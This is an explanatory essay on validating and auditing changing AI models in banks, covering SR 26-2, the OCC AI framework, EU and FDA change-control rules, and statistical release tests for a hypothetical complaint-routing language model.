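Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates the chance that a small business will default on its loan within a year. The bank enters the model in an inventory, which might record its purpose, owner and known limits. Before anyone uses the model, specialists validate it, assessing whether it performs as expected and what its limits are. The current US guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance divides validation into three components.

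Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design. If the developers used only loans from years of low interest rates, validators can object before seeing any results.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 businesses would default, and 260 did. If businesses defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the count by more than about 30. In practice, businesses tend to fail together in a recession, so validators would have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

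Ongoing monitoring after release looks for changes in products, customers or markets that might make the model less accurate. The stability index and control charts are tools for this.

All three components depend on what the agencies call effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get a model changed. An analyst who finds a flaw but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

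Internal auditors come after the validators. Under SR 26-2, they evaluate whether the bank's model risk management is rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the related policies, but they generally don't develop or validate models. For the default model, an auditor would ask whether the validators had enough data and whether anyone acted on their findings, but would not normally re-estimate default rates.

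### What changed between 2011 and 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had been the main American guidance since April 2011. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes this as a shift towards a more flexible approach based on principles. The table compares the two on the points that matter most for a changing model.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of review | Review every model at least once a year, with full validation at some fixed interval as good practice | No fixed interval |
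| Changes to a model | Validate material changes, and test the old and adjusted models against the same outcomes | Timing and nature of validation vary with the frequency and scope of changes, among other factors |
| Vendor models | Vendors should supply test results, and the bank should plan for losing the vendor's support | The bank should understand, validate and monitor the model even if it can't see the code |
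| Internal audit | A list of specific checks | A general review of whether practices are effective, where internal audit takes part |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The OCC had already begun to relax the yearly review before the new guidance. In 2025 it told community banks that they did not have to validate their models every year, according to a footnote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance.

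The specific checks for internal auditors are the greater loss. Under SR 11-7, auditors were to assess whether the model inventory was complete, whether validators did their work on time, and whether staff followed documented procedures when they updated a model, which is a test of change control. Auditors can still use the old list, but a manager who dislikes the findings can now point out that the supervisors have withdrawn it.

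The vendor provisions have also become less suited to rented language models. The attachment to the letter, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, acknowledges that a vendor might not disclose its code, data or method, but does not cover what to do when the vendor withdraws the model. A vendor's loan-default model might last for years, whereas OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down the version of GPT-4.1 that Facchini tested.

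### Guidance without enforceable standards

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to a smaller bank with many complex models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) draws the same distinction.

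So an internal auditor can report a skipped validation as a breach of the bank's own policy, if that policy requires validation, but not as a breach of a rule. This makes the policy worth testing too. If it requires validation only "when appropriate", the bank could comply without ever validating anything, which would be a deficiency in the control's design rather than its operation.

### More changes, more validation or less?

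According to Federal Reserve guidance, the timing, nature and frequency of validation vary with the "frequency and scope of model changes", the model's purpose and method, limits on data and other practical constraints. The guidance does not specify the direction in which frequent changes should affect validation. A bank could therefore cite it as a reason to validate more often, because each validation goes out of date sooner, or to make each validation lighter, because a full one takes too long.

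If validators needed six weeks to examine each new version of the sorter and the bank released one every month, they would finish their report on the January version in mid-February, two weeks after the bank replaced it.

The bank could instead hold each version back until the validators finished, but that would also delay improvements. If a new version would cut the misrouting rate from 5% to 3%, holding it for six weeks would leave about 140 more complaints in the wrong queue.

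Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model first if it gives more attention to the model's limits, informs the people affected and considers controls such as closer monitoring. When a model has a new version every month, this exception could easily become the normal procedure. An auditor should count how often the bank uses it and check that the closer monitoring took place.

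Matching the depth of validation to the scope of each change would save the most time, but scope is hard to measure. A bank that judges scope by the size of the edit would give a new sentence in a complaint sorter's prompt the lightest review, although that sentence can redirect hundreds of complaints. The bank has to judge scope by the effect on the sorter's decisions, and it must measure that effect before choosing how much validation to do.

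### The exclusion of generative AI

The agencies explain in one sentence of a footnote that they left out generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The footnote leaves each bank to choose controls for them through its general risk management. The guidance does not define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank might argue about whether a language model that only picks a queue is generative. Most readers would probably count it, because it works by writing tokens.

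The exclusion has the odd result that SR 26-2 leaves out the sorter but would cover a replacement that is easier to validate. Suppose the bank switched to an older kind of text classifier that calculates the probability that a complaint is regulated. The guidance would apply because it covers non-generative AI, even though the classifier would do the same job for the same customers and would probably change less often.

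Some critics accept the exclusion but object to the gap it left. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in the trade newspaper *American Banker*, argues that applying the 2011 framework rigidly to language models had created uncertainty and slowed careful deployment. The article therefore supports removing the framework but considers it risky to put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it monitors and tests generative AI and who provides effective challenge. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. Banks therefore have some reason to doubt that an expectation is optional just because regulators say it is.

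Others are less worried. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the lack of regulatory text on generative AI does not remove a bank's obligation to deal with the risks. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some usable tools.

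The defenders are right that a bank remains responsible for misrouted complaints whatever the guidance covers. There is also a good case for waiting, because detailed rules written for the models of 2024 would already look dated. But the gap in the guidance is especially awkward for internal auditors, who need criteria to test against. When supervisors supply none, auditors have to rely on criteria management wrote. If management has set no limit on misrouting, the auditor first has to persuade it to set one.

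Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, wrote that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening. The agencies had not required specific practices and treated the discussions mainly as fact-finding.

The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. This would invite public comments before the agencies wrote anything further. DefenseStorm (2026), a cybersecurity company that serves banks, reported that the agencies had not issued the request by mid-June. The executive summary of a new OCC framework, published in November, does not mention a request. The agencies had probably still not issued one by then, although its omission from one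 document is weak evidence.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

That November document is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that helps examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC discloses that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

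A footnote connects the framework to SR 26-2, the April guidance, whose principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic. The new framework is more applicable to the generative and agentic models that SR 26-2 left out, so it fills part of the gap, but only for examiners. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which creates no new requirements. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept.

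The framework is not binding, but banks typically comply closely with such guidance, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. An internal auditor would be sensible to treat the framework as a list of questions that examiners may ask.

The framework has 16 components in six groups. The following four bear most directly on whether a test remains valid. Details of the first three come from Morrison Foerster's client summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

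| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Model risk management | Some existing principles may be instructive, but a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the possible consequences, the rate of change, varying outputs and reliance on models that a third party updates |
| Performance monitoring | Measures and alarm limits may reflect the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, its expected variability and its rate of change. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as averages |
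| Testing | The range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is |
| Internal audit and independent challenge | Belongs to the group of components meant to provide evidence that controls continue to operate effectively |

The component on model risk at least covers the sorter's main difficulties, which are that the sorter's outputs vary and its provider can update it. But it has the same ambiguity as SR 26-2. A bank may adjust how often it does this work when a model changes frequently, but it is unclear from the summary whether that means more often or less often.

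The monitoring component is more useful, because an examiner who followed it could reasonably ask how the bank would detect a failure too rare to show up in its average error rate.

The last group has much the same purpose as a test of operating effectiveness. The heading also lists internal audit with independent challenge, but a bank should not take this as permission to combine them, because auditors would then be reviewing the results of their own advice.

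The November framework also has a sensible way to decide which systems need the most attention. The OCC suggests that banks may classify uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much authority they give the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. The sorter would rank fairly high by this test, because nobody rereads the ordinary queue and a missed deadline harms a customer. The April guidance, by contrast, excluded the sorter because of how it works.

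State supervisors moved earlier. In September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them far below $30 billion in assets, so the state guide can reach many banks that SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. The guide's audience also extends beyond banks, since *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes state regulators as beginning to define oversight of AI in financial technology companies.

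### Models that recalibrate themselves

Other countries have drawn the boundary differently. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so it could cover a system that outputs the name of a queue, whereas SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that produces quantitative estimates. Canada's Guideline E-23, which its financial supervisor published in September 2025, explicitly counts AI and machine-learning methods as models. From 1 May 2027, when the guideline takes effect, a bank would have to manage the sorter as a model in Toronto, though the American model guidance would not cover the same system in New York.

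SS1/23 is also useful for thinking about models that recalibrate themselves, meaning they adjust their own parameters as new data arrive, without anyone requesting a change. Under the statement, banks monitor a model against performance limits based on the criteria developers used to test it, and revalidate it at regular intervals. Both steps let the bank compare the changing model with a fixed reference point.

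A bank should compare a changing model with the version its validators examined, because small adjustments accumulate. Suppose a default model recalibrates itself every month, and each time its average estimate falls by 2%. A monitor that compares each month with the last would never find a change of more than 2%, but after 12 months the estimate would be 78% (0.98¹²) of the value the validators approved.

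The sorter's memory has the same problem. Each note about a correction may affect only a few complaints, but after a year the notes could have redirected hundreds. The bank could keep a copy of the sorter with the memory it had at its last validation, and run the copy and the current sorter on the same complaints each month. This works only while the provider keeps the old model available.

### The European Union's numerical thresholds

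The OCC framework suggests that a bank may reassess a system after a "material change", which is open to interpretation. European law defines the term unusually precisely for the models that banks can use, with permission, to calculate their own risk-weighted assets, which are loans and other assets adjusted for risk. A lower total means that the bank needs less capital to absorb losses, so supervisors worry most about changes that reduce the total.

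Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as adopted in 2014, a change to a credit-risk model needs approval if it reduces risk-weighted assets by at least 15% in the area the model covers, or by at least 1.5% across the whole group's credit risk. If the change reaches neither threshold but reduces risk-weighted assets in the model's area by at least 5%, the bank must notify its supervisor before making it. The bank can report smaller changes afterwards, though some kinds of change need approval or advance notice whatever their effect on risk-weighted assets.

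Suppose a model covers €8 billion of a group's €100 billion in risk-weighted assets for credit risk.

| New figure for the model's area | Change in the area | Change across the group | Numerical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7.7 billion | −3.8% | −0.3% | Report afterwards |
| €7.0 billion | −12.5% | −1.0% | Notify in advance |
| €6.6 billion | −17.5% | −1.4% | Needs approval |
| €10.0 billion | +25.0% | +2.0% | Report afterwards |

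The last row shows that the thresholds measure a change's effect on capital, not the model's accuracy. A change that raises the figure by a quarter may be a serious mistake, but it doesn't leave the bank with too little capital. The thresholds would also miss a change that left the total the same but ranked borrowers less accurately.

With this method, the bank can calculate the result before release by running both versions on the same loans, without waiting for anyone to default. It could do the same with complaints. Suppose the current sorter sends 1,000 of a month's 5,000 complaints to the regulated queue, and the new version would move 30 of those to the ordinary queue. The bank could require full validation for any change that moves at least 2% of regulated complaints to the ordinary queue. This change would need it, because it moves 3%. The 2% threshold is arbitrary, as is 15%, but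 a fixed number is harder to reinterpret than the word "material".

Such a threshold would sometimes delay improvements, because the 30 letters may not have belonged in the regulated queue. Staff could check by reading them, which would take about five hours. A more serious problem is that the comparison misses errors that both versions make, such as sending the same regulated letter to the ordinary queue. The European regulation also forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. A bank would need a similar rule, or a team could divide a large prompt change into five edits that each moved fewer than 20 letters.

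### Applying these expectations to the complaint sorter

The bank could voluntarily manage the sorter as if SR 26-2 covered it. The table shows how far it would get.

| Expectation | Could the bank meet it? | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Yes, with a separate record for each version | The bank knows when the version changes |
| Conceptual soundness | In part. The bank can explain its prompt and its choice of training letters, but not how the provider built the model | Access to the design |
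| Outcomes analysis | Yes, if reviewers read complaints and decide where each belonged | A measurable outcome |
| Ongoing monitoring | Yes | Limits that suit the current version |
| Validation before first use | Only if the bank controls the release date | Validation takes less time than a version lasts |
| Understanding a vendor's model | In part | Disclosure by the provider |
| Effective challenge | Yes, if the reviewers can stop a release | Authority, more than technical access |

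Outcomes analysis is the clearest example of an expectation that suits credit models better than complaint-routing models. Bank staff don't have to judge whether a business repaid its loan, but they do have to judge which queue is right for a complaint, and two trained reviewers may disagree. If they disagree on 4% of complaints, a measured misrouting rate of 3% is smaller than the disagreement between the people who measured it. The bank can reduce this problem by having a third reviewer settle each disagreement and by rewriting any rule that repeatedly causes disagreement.

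The sorter at least has only a few possible answers. If the bank used the same language model to write replies to customers, reviewers would have to judge the accuracy, tone and completeness of letters with no single correct version. They could still count specific faults, such as a wrong deadline, but no single error rate would summarise the model's performance.

Conceptual soundness is harder to assess for a rented model, since providers rarely disclose much about their training data. When conventional models pose this problem, the agencies accept that comparing them with other models may be more practical than examining the theory. The bank could run a rival provider's model on the same complaints and have reviewers read those on which the two models disagree. This would expose many errors cheaply, but would miss any that both models make.

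The bank's own additions are easier to examine. When a bank customises a vendor's model, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to document, justify and evaluate the adjustments as part of validation. For the sorter, this would include the fine-tuning on past complaints. It should also include the prompt, even though the people who edit it may not think of that as adjusting a model.

The expectations that assume the model stays the same are the hardest to meet. The bank can schedule time to validate its own changes before releasing them, but a provider may change the model without notice. Once the bank detects such a change, it has to treat the sorter as unvalidated until someone retests it.

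### What the internal auditor would test

Suppose the bank released 12 versions of the sorter during the year. The auditor compares the validation reports' dates with the release dates and finds that validators finished checking nine versions before release. The other three went live before validation was finished, under the exception for urgent needs. For two of those, staff doubled the number of complaints they reviewed each week, as the policy required. For the third, they did not, so the auditor records a deviation.

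These are process claims, the kind auditors can support most easily. Evidence for them also stays more relevant than a measured error rate when the model changes. The January version's error rate is weak evidence about the December version, but if the same validators used the same method on all 12 versions, evidence about how they worked in January is still relevant in December.

An auditor who only compares dates could still approve a validation that was on time but worthless. To judge whether the work was rigorous, the auditor has to examine some of it. Suppose the validators read 300 complaints for each version. The auditor could choose 59 at random from the year's 3,600, have an independent expert decide where each belonged, and compare the expert's answers with the validators'. If all 59 agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that the expert would disagree with fewer than 5% of the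 validators' decisions.

The auditor's check tests the validators rather than the sorter, so it isn't a second validation. The validators' 300 readings may support the claim that version 12 misroutes fewer than 5% of complaints, while the auditor's 59 readings support the claim that the validators can recognise a misrouted complaint. A report to the board should state the two claims separately and name the version the validators' result applies to.

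The division of work depends on the bank having validators, but a small bank may have two people who maintain the sorter and nobody independent who knows enough to challenge them. The auditor's own sample of complaints may then be the only independent evidence of how the sorter behaves. The auditor can take that sample, but should also report the lack of validation as a deficiency. If auditors validate every release themselves instead of reporting the gap, nobody will be left to check their work.

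## Approving changes in advance and retesting each release

Validators who need six weeks for each version cannot keep up with monthly releases. Makers of AI medical devices face a similar problem, because US law can require them to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before they sell a significantly changed device. The FDA lets them agree with it in advance on which changes they may make and which tests each changed version must pass. The bank's own committee could approve changes and tests for the complaint sorter in the same way.

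### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It keeps the three parts of the first final version, which the FDA published under the same title in December 2024. The table summarises the 2024 text and adds a possible equivalent for the sorter.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer supplies | Possible entry for the sorter |
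|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether people or software will make them | Fine-tune on up to 500 corrected letters, at most once a month |
| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing, with pass marks set beforehand | The new version may misroute at most one percentage point more complaints than the old one |
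| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together | Training on card-fraud letters may affect mortgage complaints |

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. By analogy, a plan for the sorter could cover a reworded prompt, but not a decision to let the sorter write replies to customers.

If a changed device fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change, but it may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. An auditor should count these retests, because each one gives a poor version another chance to pass.

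The guidance isn't binding, but a plan becomes part of the device's authorisation once the FDA accepts it. If the manufacturer then departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. A bank's own plan would have no such legal force, but it would give internal auditors the written criteria that American supervisors have not supplied for generative AI.

A plan also links process claims to behaviour claims. "Every version passed the agreed test before release" is a process claim that an auditor can check from dated records. If it is true, it is also evidence of how each version behaves, and the strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the test.

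*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and 15 of those were in radiology. The FDA published its final guidance only that December, so the figure is weak evidence of demand since then. Other regulators may also adopt such plans, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised a document on how they can do so, as reported in RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA (2026) was still asking for comments in August on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI before sale and monitor them afterwards.

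The description of modifications is the part least suited to a language model. The bank can describe its 500 training letters exactly and still not know what else the training will change. It can't describe the provider's next model at all. Most of the assurance for the sorter therefore has to come from the tests in the protocol.

### European rules on planned changes

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but not for changes that it defined during the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might therefore try to predefine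 "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy", which would cover almost anything. The FDA would probably reject that wording as too vague to test.

The EU's separate rules for medical devices don't yet provide for such plans. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can currently trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell devices whose models never change. The proposed reform would introduce change plans, but only for changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, which makers of innovative devices often can't do.

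The sorter is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, but the bank could still borrow the Act's default and fully retest any change that nobody defined beforehand. Under the American banking guidance, somebody has to decide how much validation each change needs. With the Act's default, a busy team couldn't avoid a retest by calling an undefined change minor.

### Which updates preserve a tested property

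Suppose the bank gave an auditor a list of every version it might adopt next, and the auditor wanted to know which ones keep some property of the current version. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem.

The property they study most closely is statistical parity, which compares how often a model gives a positive answer in two groups. If the sorter sends 22% of younger customers' complaints to the regulated queue and 18% of older customers' complaints, the gap is four percentage points. The auditor can't look inside the current model and sees only a sample of its decisions. The owner then tells the auditor which class of models it might switch to.

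In weak auditing, the auditor has to find one model in the class whose gap matches the current one, or comes as close as the class allows. The match must be within a chosen tolerance and hold with a chosen level of confidence. In strong auditing, the auditor has to find all the models that preserve the gap, and only those. If the bank is considering ten new prompts, weak auditing gives it one acceptable replacement, while strong auditing identifies all the acceptable ones.

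Ajarra and Basu prove that both kinds of auditing are possible for any finite class. For weak auditing, the number of labelled decisions they show to be sufficient grows in proportion to:

(18 / ε²) × ln(8N / δ)

Here N is the number of candidate models, ε is the tolerance and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With a tolerance of five points and a risk of 5%, the formula gives about 53,000 decisions for ten candidates and 86,000 for a thousand. A list a hundred times longer therefore requires only about 60% more decisions, but halving the tolerance quadruples the sample. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and an auditor would usually need far fewer decisions.

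A class can also be infinite, such as all possible weights of a certain kind of neural network. Weak auditing of such a class works only if it has a finite "SP dimension", which measures how many distinct patterns of unequal treatment its models can produce. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn, so checking a gap can require less information than learning to copy the model. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of auditing is possible. Strong auditing is difficult even for less flexible infinite classes, so Ajarra and Basu sample models from the class and estimate what share of them preserve the gap.

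Their experiments were small. They replaced a simple statistical model with a small neural network or a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on two datasets, one about criminal defendants and one about students. They leave language models to future work.

Ajarra and Basu's approach is more permissive than an earlier one by Yan and Zhang (2022), which required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu object that an owner who followed that rule could hardly change the model at all. To protect a baseline, the auditor reruns 200 old complaints and requires identical answers. This test detects changes well, but using it to decide whether to allow them has the same drawback.

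The theory requires the owner to disclose the class of possible updates. The bank can list its own ten prompts, though with so few it would be simpler to test them all. A provider is unlikely to tell customers every model that might replace the current one, and may not know them all.

Preserving a property isn't always enough. If the new version sent ten percentage points fewer complaints to the regulated queue in both age groups, the gap between the groups would still be four points, but 500 more complaints a month would go to the ordinary queue.

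### Comparing two versions on the same complaints

For a single update, the bank can run the old and new versions on the same complaints. Let n be the number of complaints, b the number that only the old version misroutes, and c the number that only the new version misroutes. The new version's error rate is higher by:

d = (c − b) / n

A non-inferiority test checks whether the new version is worse by less than a margin that somebody chose beforehand. At 95% confidence, the new version passes if:

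d + 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n < margin

Suppose the bank runs both versions on the same 1,000 complaints with a margin of one percentage point. The old version alone misroutes 10 of them, and the new version alone misroutes 12. The difference is 0.2 points and the upper limit on that difference is 0.97, so the new version narrowly passes. If testers had drawn a separate 1,000 complaints for each version and found error rates of 3.0% and 3.2%, the upper limit would have been about 1.5 points and the new version would have failed. Using the same complaints removes the possibility that one version got harder ones.

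The comparison also saves reading. With two queues, the versions agree on 978 complaints, and on each of those they are both right or both wrong. Those complaints don't affect the difference in error rates, so testers need to read only the other 22. That takes less than four hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But the comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, so somebody still has to read a random sample to estimate the error rate.

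Fibresolve, software that looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans, was updated under an FDA plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran the authorised version and its successor on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan had set a margin of ten percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
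|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, and it would have passed even with a margin of two points instead of ten. The ten-point margin was generous, since a drop that large would have meant missing about eight more of the 83 patients. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and judging by the totals, version 2 was correct on eight of them. Each version flagged 63 patients, so a monitor that only counted flags would have detected no change.

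The two versions had to give the same result for 29 of the 300 patients, because version 2 needs a measurement of lung capacity and the software falls back on version 1 when that is missing. Including cases that an update can't affect makes any difference between versions look smaller. If the bank expects a new document to affect only complaints about small fees, it should test those complaints separately, in addition to the overall rate.

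The study is limited as evidence because it reused the patients from version 1's original trial, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge, and because their affiliations include the company that makes Fibresolve.

Small losses can accumulate, as they do in a model that recalibrates itself. If the share of misrouted complaints rises by half a percentage point in each of twelve monthly versions, every version could pass a test that allows a one-point increase, but the total increase would be six points. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the last version and the original. The bank can save the original model's answers to a fixed set of complaints in case the provider retires that model. It should also set an absolute limit on the error rate. Fibresolve's second version had to meet the same minimum standards as the first, whatever the comparison showed.

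### When more decisive results are less reliable

The bank may also want to know whether its updates have widened or narrowed the gap in error rates between groups of customers. This comparison is harder to get right. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits for which they knew the right answer, at least approximately. Each audit compared an updated model with the unchanged original on the same cases over ten periods. An audit was conclusive if the whole 95% interval for the change in the gap lay below −0.5 percentage points (the gap narrowed), above +0.5 (it widened) or between the two (it barely changed).

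They calculated the intervals in several ways. Two use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the audit's own cases thousands of times to see how much the estimate varies. A percentile interval takes the middle 95% of those estimates. A basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original estimate. If the estimate is −2 and the percentile interval runs from −3.4 to +0.2, the basic interval runs from −4.2 to −0.6. Both use the same data and have the same width, but an auditor using the percentile interval would reach no conclusion, while one using the basic interval would report that the gap had narrowed.

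The table shows the results of 2,000 audits in one setting, for gaps in the rate at which the models recognised true cases.

| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Wrong, as a share of all conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 10.3% |
| Basic, with smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 11.2% |

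Auditors can reach more conclusions with the basic interval, which they would probably prefer after weeks of collecting data, but 13 audits that used it wrongly reported that the gap had narrowed. That is the most harmful mistake here, because the organisation would stop looking for the problem.

Percentile intervals did worse than basic intervals in another setting, where the gap had widened by five points. They contained the true change in only 12% of audits, compared with 69% for basic intervals, which also led to more correct conclusions. Ceross and Zhu argue that an auditor needs a method justified for the quantity being estimated and the sampling design, and they don't recommend one method for every case.

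The difficulty arises partly because the size of a gap ignores which group does better. If two groups have identical error rates, chance will still produce a gap in any sample, and these gaps can't cancel out because none is negative. Small gaps therefore look larger than they are. In one of the paper's examples, a true increase of five points appears as about three on average, and collecting ten periods of data instead of one doesn't correct this understatement. The plain misrouting rate doesn't have this problem, which is a good reason to base the sorter's main release test on it.

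The gap between two groups can also narrow while the error rate for one of them rises. In an example using US Census employment records, updating narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted the same records to represent the population, the gap widened by 0.53 points. The bank should therefore report each group's error rate as well as the gap, and decide on the weights, the margin and the type of interval before anyone sees the results. An auditor can check the timing by comparing the date of the written protocol with the date of the first test.

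### Release tests that developers learn to pass

A release test becomes less informative each time developers use it. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it.

Repeated attempts are a problem even if the test cases are always new. Suppose the model team writes 20 prompts, all with a true misrouting rate of 5%, and will release any prompt that routes 59 random complaints without an error. Each prompt has less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 63%.

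A fixed set of test letters makes this worse. After each failure, an engineer can add the misrouted letter to the prompt as an example. The sorter will eventually route every test letter correctly without necessarily getting better at routing other letters. The engineer may do this without intending to cheat, since correcting known errors is part of the job.

The bank can hide the test letters from developers, tell them only whether a version passed, and replace the letters regularly, but developers then can't see the errors they need to fix. A sensible compromise is to keep an open set of past failures for developers to study and a hidden set of recent complaints for deciding whether a version goes live. Staff should log every attempt, including abandoned ones, so that an auditor can see how many tries a version took to pass.

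The auditor can also compare release tests with live results. If new versions misroute 1% of the hidden letters but 4% of real complaints, either developers have learned what is in the test or the complaints have changed. In both cases the bank needs new test letters.

### How far good controls can reduce direct testing

The PCAOB's rules for auditing accounts require auditors to test the figures directly, using substantive procedures, even when they judge the controls over those figures to be strong. Finding no errors in the figures doesn't prove that a control works, though the rules let auditors consider that result when deciding how much to test the control.

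For the sorter, the queue decisions correspond to the figures, and the controls are those the bank applies to the sorter, such as change control and the release test. By the same reasoning, strong controls could justify reading fewer complaints, but some reading would always be necessary.

Auditors often describe this trade-off with a simple model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that the auditor passes a sorter with too high an error rate. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that the error rate would be too high without controls. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the bank's controls fail to prevent or correct an excessive error rate, and detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor misses it in their own reading.

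If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 1, detection risk can be 0.05 divided by control risk. The table uses the usual sample-size formula with a tolerable rate of 5%.

| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Clean complaints needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 28 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 14 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0 |

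The PCAOB's rule excludes the case in the last row, in which the arithmetic would allow an auditor who is very confident in the controls to read nothing.

Halving control risk spares the auditor only 14 letters, or a little over two hours of reading. Testing change control well enough to justify the lower figure would almost certainly take longer, so saving reading time isn't a good reason to do it, though the bank has other reasons.

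A control risk of 0.5 is a judgement, and no measurement shows that good change control halves the chance of a high error rate. Control risk must also vary with the kind of change. If the provider changes the AI model without notice, the bank's approval procedure never starts, so control risk for that change should be close to 1 unless monitoring would catch it.

Multiplying the risks assumes that the controls and the auditor fail for unrelated reasons. If the bank's testers and the auditor both use an outdated definition of a regulated complaint, they will miss the same errors.

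The audit risk figure is also easy to misread as the share of passing versions that are bad. Suppose half of all new versions misroute 5% of complaints and the other half misroute 1%. A bad version has a 10% chance of routing all 45 sampled complaints correctly, and a good one has a 64% chance, so about 13.5% of the versions that pass are bad. The model gives an audit risk of 5%, which is the chance, before testing, that a version is bad and will pass.

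### A plan for the complaint sorter

The bank can combine these methods in one plan. Management should write and run it, and internal auditors should test it.

| Part | What management does | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Change record | Lists the allowed changes, numbers every version and compares the live system with the record each day | Whether every version in the routing log has an entry, and whether each change was on the list |
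| Release test | Runs the old and new versions on 1,000 recent complaints with a one-point margin, then tests the new one on hidden regulated complaints | Whether staff set the margin and method first and logged every attempt |
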